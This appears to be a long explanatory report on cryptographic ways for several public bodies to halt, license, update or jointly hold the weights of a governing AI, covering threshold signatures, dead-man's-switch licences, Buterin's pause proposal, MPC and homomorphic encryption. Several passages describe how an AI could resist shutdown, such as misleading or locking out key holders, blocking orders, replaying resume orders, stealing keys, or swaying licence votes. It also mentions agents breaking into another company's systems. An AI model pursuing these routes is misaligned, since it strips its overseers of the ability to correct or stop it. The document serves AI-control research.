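*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) describes a compromise called TAPS. The public can verify that enough holders signed, but identifying them requires a secret tracing key. In the general version, the signers make an accountable signature, such as a set of six individual signatures. They encrypt it so that only the tracing key can decrypt it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the signature is valid without revealing it. The paper also gives two more efficient versions based on Schnorr signatures. For a governing AI,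 much would depend on who has the tracing key. The nine bodies could split it among several courts and require a minimum number of them to take part in using it.

### What a safe order must contain

All of these schemes prove that a quorum approved a particular string of text. If that text is carelessly written, an attacker can do damage with a valid signature. A safe order needs to include at least the system it applies to, the exact command, a unique number, and an expiry date.

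If an order doesn't name the system it applies to, a drill can lead to a real shutdown. The nine bodies might sign "halt" for a test copy of the AI, and anyone who saved the signed message could send it to the live one. The order should specify which copies and sites it covers.

If the signatures cover only a reference such as "order 18 approved", whoever delivers the order can choose the contents of order 18. Even "halt" can be too vague for a system that runs power stations, because it could mean cutting the power at once or handing control to human operators first.

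The unique number is a nonce, which prevents replays. Without it, an attacker could resend an old stop order every time the system restarted. Replaying an order to resume is arguably worse, because an AI that had kept a copy could use it to undo every later halt. A counter is a convenient nonce because the machine only has to store the highest number it has accepted and reject any that isn't higher. This fails if someone can restore the machine's memory from an old backup. A random nonce issued by the machine would also work, but the machine could then block an order by not issuing one.

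Two different orders might carry the same number. In a 6-of-9 scheme any two quorums share at least three members, so this can happen only if at least three holders sign both orders. A 3-of-9 scheme lacks this protection because two quorums may share no members. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes servers that record audits of private data. Each server accepts one signed entry per name and sequence number and refuses any later entry that differs, a rule that would help here too.

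An order without an expiry date can stay partly signed for years. If five bodies sign during a crisis that then passes, a thief who keeps those signatures needs only one more, perhaps from a key stolen ten years later. This risk applies to separate signatures and to BLS, but leftover FROST contributions are much less useful to a thief because they work only in the session they were made for. An expiry date also limits an attack that drand describes, in which an attacker collects everyone else's partial signatures and withholds its own, so that only it can complete the signature. With a stop order, the attacker could then choose when the shutdown happens.

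If orders expire, a machine may reject a genuine one that arrives late. Karamuk and colleagues measured this with a limit of two to five seconds. Their signed entries carry the current round number of the drand network, and the servers reject any that arrive too late. When the sender took the round number from a public relay, which often lagged, the servers accepted only 70% of entries sent without deliberate delay. Using the sender's own clock as well raised acceptance to 97%. A stop order can allow days instead of seconds, but the machine still needs a clock that the AI can't set forward.

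An expiry date doesn't show when the holders signed. Karamuk and colleagues point out that a round number doesn't either, because the schedule is public. They note that including the random value from that round would prove the signature was made after it. Including such a value in a stop order would prevent anyone from collecting signatures years ahead for an emergency that hadn't happened.

### Correction by signed update

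Key holders may want to change how a governing AI behaves without switching it off. They can do this with the same signatures if the hardware loads new weights or rules only when a quorum has approved them. A file of weights may be hundreds of gigabytes, so the holders sign its hash, and the hardware won't load a file with any other hash. The AI would also need the quorum's approval to rewrite itself, unless it could bypass the hardware.

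An update needs the four elements of a stop order, with a version number as the counter. Without the version number, an attacker could reinstall an old version that has a known flaw and a genuine signature. The update should also include the hash of the version it replaces, so that nobody can apply it to a model it wasn't written for. According to drand, its original network links messages in a similar way, by signing each round number together with the previous signature. Stop orders shouldn't be linked this way, because a machine that missed order 17 still has to obey order 18.

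The signed hash has to cover everything that shapes the system's behaviour, including its weights, its standing instructions and the software around the model. An AI that keeps a long-term memory or goes on learning changes every day without a signature. Designers would have to forbid such changes, limit them, or accept that the running system will drift from the version the quorum approved.

Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, so the holders have to rely on tests and on a screen that shows them the hash their device is signing. A bad update can also do more harm than a bad stop order, such as removing the AI's willingness to be corrected, which is a reason to require more signatures for an update than for a halt, perhaps seven of nine instead of five. If the holders use threshold signatures, each kind of order would have its own key.

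### A threshold signature every three seconds

drand already provides a continuous test of threshold signing. Its members use threshold BLS to sign the number of each round, and the hash of the signature is a public random value that nobody could predict or choose. Its newer network, quicknet, has done this every three seconds since August 2023, or 28,800 times a day. The older network signs every 30 seconds, and drand (2023) reported that it had not missed a round in three years.

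The members call themselves the League of Entropy. Founders include the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile. The League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* puts the membership now at over twenty independent organisations, while drand puts it at 15. In October 2023 the threshold was 12 of 22 nodes. It may have changed since, but drand's rules require it to be more than half the nodes.

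Members can join or leave without changing the public key, because the old group can redistribute the shares to the new one. Filecoin, a data storage network that depends on drand, is paying for this redistribution every quarter. A body that oversees an AI for thirty years would need a similar process, and drand is good evidence that organisations on several continents can keep running one.

Connection faults during a software update left drand's test network below the threshold, so it produced signatures only intermittently (drand, *testnet ceremony post mortem*, 2024). A year later, a member reported a serious flaw that had been in the software for eight months, and the developers fixed it within a day (McClurg, *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, 2025).

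Drand's record of millions of signatures is weak evidence of how long nine public bodies would take to sign a stop order. Drand's computers sign automatically, and the message is just the number of the current round, which nobody has any reason to oppose. The nine bodies would have to read the order, argue about it and perhaps resist pressure not to sign.

### Towards official standards

NIST's call for threshold schemes, IR 8214C, became final in January 2026 and requires submitters to present a preview first. NIST has received 60 preview write-ups in three phases and held the last of the preview talks on 13 October 2026. The write-ups cover FROST, several other versions of threshold Schnorr, threshold BLS, and a number of designs meant to resist quantum computers. FROST belongs to the class for methods that NIST already specifies, while BLS belongs to the class for methods it doesn't, which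 may matter to governments that can buy only approved cryptography.

Full packages come next, each with a technical specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. NIST has not yet set deadlines for them. Brandão and Peralta explain that a period of public analysis will follow, leading to a report that may recommend further steps. An official US standard for threshold signatures is therefore some way off, and anyone building a stop order before then would have to rely on documents such as RFC 9591 or count separate signatures.

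## Should signatures be needed to stop the AI or to keep it running?

Under a stop order, a governing AI keeps running if nobody signs anything. A running licence reverses that default. It is a signed permission with an expiry date, and the hardware halts the AI unless a new licence arrives before the old one expires.

*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) describes both arrangements for a last-resort switch against hostile AI. Devices would lock the AI out either when they received a broadcast kill signal or when a regular "All-OK" signal failed to arrive. The second is a dead man's switch, like the handle that brakes a train when the driver lets go. *Provably safe systems* (2023) applies this to AI chips, which would stop working without a steady supply of digital tokens called a "crypto drip". The paper credits the idea to Anthony Aguirre, whose essay *Keep the Future Human*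 describes licences that each cover a fixed amount of time or computation. If the amounts are small, the AI needs a new licence almost continuously.

### Who can halt the AI?

When k of n holders must sign, any n−k+1 of them can block the signature by refusing. If seven of nine must sign a stop order, it takes seven holders to halt the AI, and three can keep it running by refusing. If seven of nine must instead sign a licence for the AI to run, three can halt it by refusing, and it takes seven to keep it running.

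Comparing the two designs at the same threshold is usually misleading. A 7-of-9 stop order matches a 3-of-9 running licence, because under both, any seven holders can halt the AI and any three can keep it running. In general, a k-of-n stop order matches an (n−k+1)-of-n running licence, so the thresholds are the same for 5-of-9.

A 7-of-9 stop order and a 3-of-9 licence are equivalent only when all nine bodies take part. An absent body can't sign, so absences make the AI more likely to keep running under a stop order and more likely to halt under a licence. If two bodies are out of reach, all seven others have to sign the stop order to stop the AI. Under the licence, five refusals are enough, because they leave only two bodies willing to sign.

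### The odds with nine independent holders

Suppose each of the nine bodies has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable to sign. A 7-of-9 stop order fails if three or more are unavailable. The chance that exactly j are unavailable is the number of ways to choose j bodies from nine, times 0.1^j × 0.9^(9−j). This gives 38.7% for none, 38.7% for one and 17.2% for two, leaving a 5.3% chance that the order fails.

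Forging an order requires seven corrupt bodies. If each body has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the same formula gives a chance of about 3 in a million that an order could be forged.

| Signatures required | Too few holders available to sign | Enough corrupt holders to sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 4-of-9 | 0.006% | 0.83% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6-of-9 | 0.83% | 0.006% |
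| 7-of-9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |

For a stop order, the middle column is the chance that a needed halt fails, and the last column is the chance that someone forges one. For a running licence, the middle column is the chance of an accidental halt at any single renewal, and the last column is the chance that corrupt holders can keep a dangerous AI running against everyone else's wishes.

The nine bodies may need to issue a stop order only once in a decade, but they would have to renew a weekly licence 52 times a year, and any renewal could fail. If each renewal of a 7-of-9 licence had a 5.3% chance of failing, the licence would lapse by accident between two and three times a year. A 5-of-9 licence would lapse about once in 22 years. These figures are probably too pessimistic for routine renewals, because each body has a week to prepare and sign, whereas an emergency may come in the middle of the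 night. Regular renewals also reveal lost keys and broken equipment early. Without drills, the holders of stop-order keys might discover such faults only during an emergency.

If each body is unavailable 20% of the time instead of 10%, the 7-of-9 failure rate rises from 5.3% to 26%, and the 5-of-9 rate from 0.09% to 2%. The calculation also assumes that the bodies fail independently, which is optimistic because one war or software flaw can affect several at once. The smallest numbers in the table are therefore the least reliable.

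### What an AI would have to do to keep running

If stopping an AI requires signatures from seven of nine key holders, the AI can block the order by misleading, distracting or locking out three of them while the others are trying to stop it. It could also keep a completed order from reaching the hardware.

None of this would help the AI under a 7-of-9 running licence, because it would need seven signatures in every licence period. Cutting the connection would block new signatures, so the AI would halt sooner. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building licence checks into AI chips and uses a dead man's switch for a similar reason. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

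Part of that advantage comes from the choice of threshold. The AI needs three holders to block a 7-of-9 stop order or to renew the matching 3-of-9 licence. To block the stop order, it has to make them do nothing, while to renew the licence it has to make them sign every week. Getting signatures is probably harder, though less so if the holders come to see renewal as a formality. When an AI runs the power stations and has done nothing visibly wrong, everyone expects the holders to sign again. If a body automates its signature, as drand's members do, the licence starts to work like a stop order, because the AI keeps running until someone at that body notices a problem and intervenes.

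An AI that stole a quorum's keys could issue its own weekly licences, without persuading any of the holders, until they replaced their keys. Petrie warns that a thief with the authorisation keys could issue unlimited licences, and suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Persuasion may be the harder problem to fix. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) model an AI agent that runs on licences from the people it affects. Before each period, people contribute a special currency for or against letting it run. The model adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so many small contributions can outweigh a large one. Five supporters who give 4 each count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts for 36, even though the supporters gave only 20 in total. If support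 is far enough ahead of opposition, the agent gets a signed licence for a limited time and amount of computation, and the hardware halts it when either runs out.

The formula limits the influence of wealth but not that of the agent. An agent could perform well while people are judging it, or campaign for itself with fake supporters, and then receive its licence from a vote it had shaped. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. They offer some partial defences, such as settling claims for damages by verified outcomes instead of public feeling, but no proof that any voting rule would resist such an agent. They also point out that whoever holds the key that signs licences has the real authority. If a threshold of representatives holds it, the agent can bypass the public and try to influence just enough of them to sign.

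### How long a halt takes

A running licence on its own can't stop an AI before the licence expires. If the nine bodies renew it every Monday and discover a serious problem on Monday evening, they may have to wait nearly a week for the AI to stop. For problems that appear at random times, the average wait is half the licence period.

Spare licences can lengthen the delay. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes an earlier design in which a chip whose licence has run out checks its memory for another unused one. Ideally, the chip stores several so that work isn't interrupted needlessly. An owner with ten weekly licences in reserve could keep going for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. The licences are also measured in clock cycles instead of days, so one meant to cover a week of constant work would last longer on a chip that was sometimes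 idle. A firm limit on the delay requires licences with a calendar expiry date, or a strict cap on how many an owner can store.

Stop orders can be faster, but they aren't instant either. The nine bodies have to collect the signatures, which may take days if parliaments have to vote. Even then, some of the AI's earlier instructions may take effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a shutdown protocol for an agent that acts through many outside services. A central ledger cancels the agent's authority in one step and refuses it any new permissions. But a request that the ledger approved earlier can still go through at any service that hasn't yet put up a barrier. The protocol therefore treats the shutdown as incomplete until every service has proved that its barrier is in place. A governing AI might have thousands of payments and instructions under way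 when the last signature arrives.

Chandra and colleagues accept that an agent may take irreversible actions before a halt takes effect. They therefore limit their model to agents whose mistakes people can mostly undo, and exclude weapons and anything that could cause a catastrophe. They rate an agent that allocates resources for a city or a power grid as a strong fit. A governing AI with authority over several countries would start with that kind of work but could easily go beyond it.

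### Buterin's weekly signatures

The best-known proposal to require signatures to keep AI running would cover most of the world's AI hardware. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made it in *d/acc* (January 2025), an essay on developing defensive technologies without concentrating power. Every industrial-scale AI machine would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received a signature from each of three major international bodies every week. At least one of those bodies would have to be independent of any military. Buterin wants people to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give humanity more time to prepare.

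The same signatures would work on every device, so once they were public, the three bodies would have no practical way to let one country or company continue while the others stopped. Buterin adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. Without that proof, the bodies might secretly give the signatures to a favoured owner. Under Petrie's scheme, by contrast, the authorities issue each licence in response to a random number from a particular chip, so they can choose whose chips run.

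Buterin supports this plan only if legal liability for harm from AI isn't enough. He argues that the ability to pause would do little harm to developers until somebody used it. He expects a large cut in computing power to matter even as AI methods change, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power across several generations of the technology. Cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people win a fast-moving struggle against a runaway AI.

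Buterin's other arguments are political. Restricting the scheme to industrial hardware would avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries. Having to go online every week for a signature would also discourage anyone from extending it to consumer devices. Inspectors could check machines at random. And because the lock would be in the hardware, governments would struggle to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. He prefers equal limits for everyone to export controls, which are based on the assumption that only one side is trustworthy.

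Since all three bodies must sign, any one of them can halt all the machines, deliberately or by accident. If each body had an independent 10% chance of missing a week, the machines would stop in 27% of weeks. To keep accidental halts to one a decade, each body could miss only about one week in thirty years. With the same 10% chance, a 2-of-3 rule would stop the machines in only 2.8% of weeks, but two bodies could then keep them running over the objections of the third.

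A deliberate halt could take up to a week, which is short compared with a pause of one or two years but long if an AI is already attacking something. The scheme is also poorly suited to correcting a single governing AI, because a body that refused to sign would also stop nearly every other large AI system in the world, including any that hospitals relied on. The scheme treats all these systems equally to prevent favouritism, so a body with real doubts about one might still sign to avoid stopping the others.

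Buterin admits that the plan has gaps and calls it a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so the pause would only buy time to build better defences. He still favours it. In December 2025, Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reported that he responded to the US senator's proposed moratorium on new data centres by arguing for building an emergency pause button instead of slowing AI development now.

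Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that one commenter on the original proposal called it naive to expect such a pause without military enforcement, which the commenter was sure would not happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought it easier than other kinds of pause, because governments would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. Anyone who wanted to defect would then have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months, instead of quietly flipping a few switches. This is a reasonable answer about later cheating, but it doesn't explain why rival powers would agree to install the lock. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that a pause also needs legal rules and a way to trace chips, and could collapse if either is missing.

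The scheme would also take years to become effective, because chips sold before it began would have no lock. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, even if every new chip had the lock, the old ones would still provide a tenth of the total after almost three years and a hundredth after five and a half. A 90% cut would therefore not be possible until about three years after the first locked chips went on sale.

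### When essential services depend on a signature

An accidental halt of a governing AI could leave several countries with nothing to schedule their power stations. Under a 7-of-9 licence, a hostile state could also halt the system by knocking three of the nine signing bodies offline, without forging a signature. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how to prevent a misaligned AI from misusing an off switch to shut down other AI systems, and causing a missed renewal would be one way to do that.

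Lost keys have opposite effects in the two designs. If three of the nine holders permanently lose their keys under a 7-of-9 stop order, nobody can ever stop the AI with a signed order. Under a 7-of-9 licence, the AI halts when the current licence expires and can't restart. Petrie notes that chips would likewise be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every authorisation key. Encrypted backups in several locations, which Petrie recommends, reduce this risk but give thieves more copies to steal.

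Whether a running licence is worth the extra halts depends largely on whether the AI would resist. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people need to stop it. With a 5-of-9 rule and the 10% figure from before, a stop order would fail by chance about once in 112,000 years, while a weekly licence would lapse by accident about once in 22 years. The licence would then make sense only if an AI that nobody could stop were at least 5,200 times as bad as an accidental halt, so a stop order looks better for an obedient system that merely makes mistakes. But if the AI could defeat half of all stop orders, and the licence always worked when the holders refused to renew it, stop orders would fail once in 200 years and the ratio would fall to about nine. The case for a licence is therefore much stronger when people fear the AI might resist.

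The simplest way to prevent accidental halts is to make licences last longer. Petrie suggests periods of several days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection, send licences by satellite or carry them on a storage device. Overlapping licences help even more. If the nine bodies sign every week but each licence lasts four weeks, the AI halts only after four missed renewals in a row. With a 7-of-9 rule, the chance of missing any particular four is about 8 in a million, compared with 5.3% for a single monthly renewal. Real failures often last longer than a week, so the improvement would be smaller. Both arrangements can delay a deliberate halt by up to four weeks.

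A grace period after expiry adds to the delay in the same way. A one-week licence with three days' grace gives a hostile AI as much time as a ten-day licence. The extra days are useful only if people act differently during them, for example by sounding an alarm and handing the power stations over to human operators. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that AI companies offer, describes a commercial version of this, in which OpenAI announces in advance when it will retire a model so that customers can move to another. The length of notice varies.

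An expired licence could also leave the AI in a reduced mode. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that shut down or run at reduced capacity without a valid licence. *Beyond Training* lists similar steps at Anthropic, which can throttle, suspend or terminate access for customers who break its rules. A governing AI might keep running power stations on their existing schedule but lose the authority to spend money or issue regulations.

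The hardware can enforce only part of this. It can limit how much the AI computes but can't distinguish a power schedule from a regulation, so the courts and banks that receive the AI's orders would have to reject them. An AI in reduced mode could still do harm. Where possible, a simple backup system that doesn't need the AI would be safer and would fit Critch and Krueger's advice not to build systems whose sudden halt causes widespread damage.

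Another option is to require signatures only after someone raises an alarm. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed its emergency procedure after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When an automated monitor reports dangerous behaviour, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Under a similar rule, any two of the nine bodies could raise an alarm, and the AI would halt after 24 hours unless five signed to let it continue. Routine absences would no longer stop the power stations, but someone would still have to notice the problem, and the alarm would have to reach the hardware.

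The rules for restarting also matter. Chandra and colleagues require more support to start an agent than to continue one, so that small changes in opinion don't keep switching it on and off. They also want a halt to pause the agent for review instead of killing it instantly. If a governing AI needed seven signatures to start and five to continue, three bodies that wanted to get rid of it couldn't halt it, but they could wait for an accidental lapse and then block the restart. To prevent this, the founding agreement could let five bodies restart the AI within a few days of a lapse, provided nobody had formally voted to stop it.

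The nine bodies could use both a stop order and a running licence. If each required five of the nine signatures, and the bodies renewed a four-week licence every week, any five could halt the AI immediately by signing a stop order. If the AI blocked the order, the same five could halt it within four weeks by refusing to renew the licence. The two thresholds have to be chosen together. If both were 7-of-9, any three bodies could halt the AI by refusing to renew, so requiring seven signatures on a stop order would protect it only until the current licence expired.

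## Can an AI be made unable to run without the key holders?

Stop orders and running licences both rely on hardware that checks signatures, so anyone who copies an AI's weights onto ordinary hardware can ignore them. The key holders would have much stronger control if the weights were useless without their help.

Cryptography offers several ways to make an AI depend on its key holders. The holders can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine they trust, which adds little computation but relies heavily on that machine. They can split the weights among their own computers and compute every answer together. They can also run the model in encrypted form, so that nobody can read its answers until a quorum decrypts them. The last two methods don't rely on one machine to keep the weights secret, but both are currently far too slow for a large model.

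### Releasing a key to a protected machine

Under a 6-of-9 rule, the cheap method works like this:

1. Technicians encrypt the weights with a random key, split the key among the nine holders with Shamir's scheme, and delete the key and the readable file.
2. To start the AI, a protected machine, built so that even its owner can't read its memory, sends the holders a signed report of the software it is running and a new public key.
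3. Each holder who agrees encrypts its share with that public key and sends it to the machine.
4. Once it has six shares, the machine recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts the model.

Protected mode slows language models only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 chips lost 4–8% of their throughput in this mode, and less with larger inputs. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a file format for encrypted weights and lists Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML as tools that already run encrypted models in certain formats.

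After step 4, though, the machine can run without the holders, because it has the weights in readable form and can keep using them for as long as it has power. A refusal only matters the next time the machine starts. The holders could insist on software that restarts every week, which would turn the release of the key into a running licence, with the same trade-off between accidental halts and unwanted survival. Unlike an ordinary licence, this would also prevent a thief who copies the stored file from running it anywhere.

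Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan by William MacAskill, would have nine states share control of an AI's weights. The founders of this joint project to build AGI would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decryption would need the agreement of two thirds of the founders (6 of 9). Half of the project's data centres would be in the US and half in other founding states. All of them would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding state could use. MacAskill wants both measures to guard against the US taking full control of the data centres once it has an AGI.

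The rule for the key doesn't match the rule for votes. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders, so the US, which would have 52% of the votes, could block any of them. But any six of the eight other founders could decrypt the weights without the US, even though all eight together have only 15% of the votes. The cryptography would allow this even if the treaty forbade it.

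A bigger problem is that splitting the key protects only the stored file. If the US seized its data centres while the AI was running there, it would have machines containing the decrypted weights, and only the design of those machines would stop it from reading the weights. The kill switches might be more useful than the split key against that kind of seizure, provided they still worked from abroad. MacAskill expects many of the plan's details to be wrong, and this one would need a lot more work.

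### Computing with numbers that nobody knows

Multi-party computation (MPC) lets a model run without any one machine holding all the weights. Several computers each keep a share of every weight, and they calculate the model's answer together without ever combining their shares to recover the weights. A language model mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so one addition and one multiplication are enough to show how most of the calculation works under MPC.

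Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comet*, describe the common method for two servers, in which the shares of each number add up to that number. Suppose a weight is 42 and an input is 2, with arithmetic modulo 97 as before:

| | Real value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight x | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| Input y | 2 | 80 | 19 |
| Sum x + y | 44 | 13 | 31 |

To add the two numbers, each server adds its own two shares. Server A gets 110, which is 13 modulo 97, and server B gets 31. These are shares of the correct sum, 44, and the servers didn't need to exchange any messages.

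Multiplication is harder, because the product of two sums includes terms such as 30 × 19 that neither server can work out alone. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. All three are prepared in advance and shared in the same way. Let a be 10 (shares 4 and 6) and b be 90 (shares 60 and 30). Their product is 900, so c is 27 modulo 97 (shares 7 and 20).

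1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, giving 26 and 6. They reveal these results and add them up to get d = 32.
2. They do the same with y and b. Their results are 20 and 86, so e = 9.
3. Since x = a + d and y = b + e, the product xy equals c + d·b + e·a + d·e. Server A computes 7 + 32 × 60 + 9 × 4 = 1963, which is 23 modulo 97. Server B also adds d·e, and computes 20 + 32 × 30 + 9 × 6 + 32 × 9 = 1322, which is 61.

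The shares 23 and 61 add up to 84, which is 42 × 2. The servers revealed 32 and 9 to each other, but they can't learn anything about the weight or the input from these numbers as long as a and b are random and never reused.

Whoever prepared the triple knows that a is 10, and can add the revealed 32 to get the weight. In Comet, a trusted third party prepares all the triples. Nine public bodies that distrust one another would have to prepare them jointly, which is possible but slower. They could also use Shamir's shares instead of simple sums, because his recovery formula is linear too. Any k of the bodies could then carry out these steps.

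### What a group can compute, and when it fails

In *How to Play Any Mental Game* (1987), Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that a group can compute any function this way. Their proof assumes that the attacker has limited computing power and that trapdoor functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. If everyone follows the protocol, the secrets are safe even when all but one of the parties pool what they see. If some parties break the protocol, a majority must be honest to guarantee that everyone gets a correct result, so a group of nine bodies can tolerate four cheats.

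In *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988) dropped the assumption that the attacker has limited computing power. Their protocol requires a private channel between every two parties. It keeps the secrets if fewer than half the parties conspire while following the rules, and it withstands cheating by fewer than a third. With nine bodies, it tolerates up to four conspirators who follow the rules, or up to two who cheat.

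The protocol uses Shamir's scheme, and each body multiplies its own shares directly. A 5-of-9 rule hides each number in a polynomial of degree 4, so the product of two numbers lies on a polynomial of degree 8. Determining that polynomial takes nine points, so all nine bodies must take part in every multiplication. A 6-of-9 rule would need eleven bodies, more than there are. Beaver triples avoid this problem while the model is running, but whoever makes the triples has to deal with it instead.

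Neither theorem guarantees a fair result when half or more of the parties are dishonest. A protocol is fair if nobody can get the result while keeping it from the others. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors Are Faulty*, showed that this is impossible to guarantee in general. Suppose two parties exchange messages to toss a coin. Neither has any idea of the result at the start and both know it at the end, so at some point one must have a better idea of it than the other. If that party dislikes the likely result, it can stop and leave the other with a worse guess. Adding rounds shrinks this advantage but never removes it. Cryptographers have since found fair protocols for some calculations, but there can't be one for every calculation.

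In a shared AI, five dishonest bodies out of nine could get an answer and stop the other four from seeing it. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the bigger worry is that the same five could pool their shares, reassemble the weights and run the AI in private. Cleve's result matters more if the founders require all nine shares, because even eight conspirators then couldn't reassemble the weights. Any one body could stop the AI under that rule, and a body that quit at the right moment might be the only one to have seen the answer.

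### Minutes per token

Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that run such models under MPC, homomorphic encryption or a mixture. They took published costs for models with 7 to 13 billion weights and projected them to larger ones:

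| System and method | Time per token, 7–13 billion weights | Data exchanged per token | Projected time, 70 billion | Projected time, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, two servers and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | about 2 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| PUMA, three servers | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | about 27 minutes | about 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee, two parties | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | about 2.3 hours | about 13 hours |
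| NEXUS, homomorphic encryption, one request at a time | about 28 minutes | not given | about 4 hours | about 23 hours |

An ordinary computer with several GPUs runs a 70-billion-weight model at tens of milliseconds per token. A 500-token answer from a model of that size would take more than nine days at PUMA's projected speed. SIGMA looks much faster, but its time excludes the preparation, when a dealer must create and deliver about 1.4 terabytes of single-use keys for one run of the larger model. Das and colleagues estimate that delivery alone would take 20 minutes on a fast local network.

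The figures in the table are hard to compare. Of 1,891 possible pairs of systems, Das and colleagues found only one whose results are directly comparable. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives PUMA about five minutes per token, nearly double the figure above, which excludes the time needed to read the prompt. For BumbleBee, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes, while Das and colleagues give nearly fourteen. Despite these differences, private computation takes a thousand to a hundred thousand times as long as ordinary use.

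Most of the delay in MPC comes from sending data. Yan and colleagues found that existing methods took over an hour to produce 16 tokens with a 7-billion-weight model on a 5-gigabit-per-second link, and communication accounted for more than 90% of that time. Comet predicts which parts of the calculation will come out as zero and skips them, making it about two to two and a half times as fast as earlier systems. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improved on SIGMA by a factor of 1.24 to 1.5, with the weights public by default. These are respectable gains for single papers, but MPC would have to become thousands of times faster to close the gap.

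Nine public bodies would probably run the model more slowly than the table suggests. The published systems use two or three servers, and most assume that every server follows the protocol. Protecting against servers that cheat makes the system considerably slower. PUMA's servers shared a local network of 20 gigabits per second, whereas the bodies would be in different countries. Das and colleagues calculate that on a link of 100 megabits per second, the data for one token of a 70-billion-weight model would take between 24 and 77 minutes to send. The bodies could hire three data centres instead, but the operators could then collude to reassemble the weights and bypass the 6-of-9 rule.

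Among the systems that Das and colleagues count, the largest model run with full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. Public models had passed a trillion weights by 2025. FLUTE has reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation, but Das and colleagues exclude it because its guarantee is weaker. They also warn that attackers have recovered weights from schemes that shuffle them instead of encrypting them. For now, a quorum could jointly run a small model slowly on a few questions, but it is far from being able to run a system that schedules power stations.

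### Running a model while it stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. A toy cipher with the secret key 1001 shows how this is possible. You encrypt a digit by adding a small random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1001. You decrypt the result by dividing it by 1001 and taking the last digit of the remainder.

The digit 3 might be encrypted as 3 + 20 + 5005 = 5028, and 2 as 2 + 10 + 7007 = 7019. A server that doesn't know the key can add these to get 12,047. The key holder divides that by the key, gets a remainder of 35, and reads the last digit, 5, which is the correct sum. If the server multiplies the encrypted numbers instead, it gets 35,291,532. Dividing by the key then leaves 276, and the key holder reads 6, the correct product.

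The random multiples of 10 are noise, and they grow with every step. If the server multiplies by 5028 once more, the remainder is 342 and the key holder reads 2 instead of 8, the last digit of 3 × 2 × 3. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations of any length, needs a way to clear the noise without decrypting. This step, called bootstrapping, is slow. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) needed 3.02 seconds for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and bootstrapping took 1.78 of them. That comes to about 97 seconds per token on one A100 chip, which they estimated from the timings of separate parts. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 366 seconds to pass a 128-token input through the same model on an H100.

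Both systems encrypt the user's question to hide it from the company that runs the model, but that company keeps the weights in readable form and can run the model without asking any key holder. To give a quorum control, the weights have to be encrypted too, so that the server multiplies two encrypted numbers instead of an encrypted number and a known weight. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), this takes substantially more computation. The times that Yu and Fan report are therefore best read as a minimum for a model with encrypted weights.

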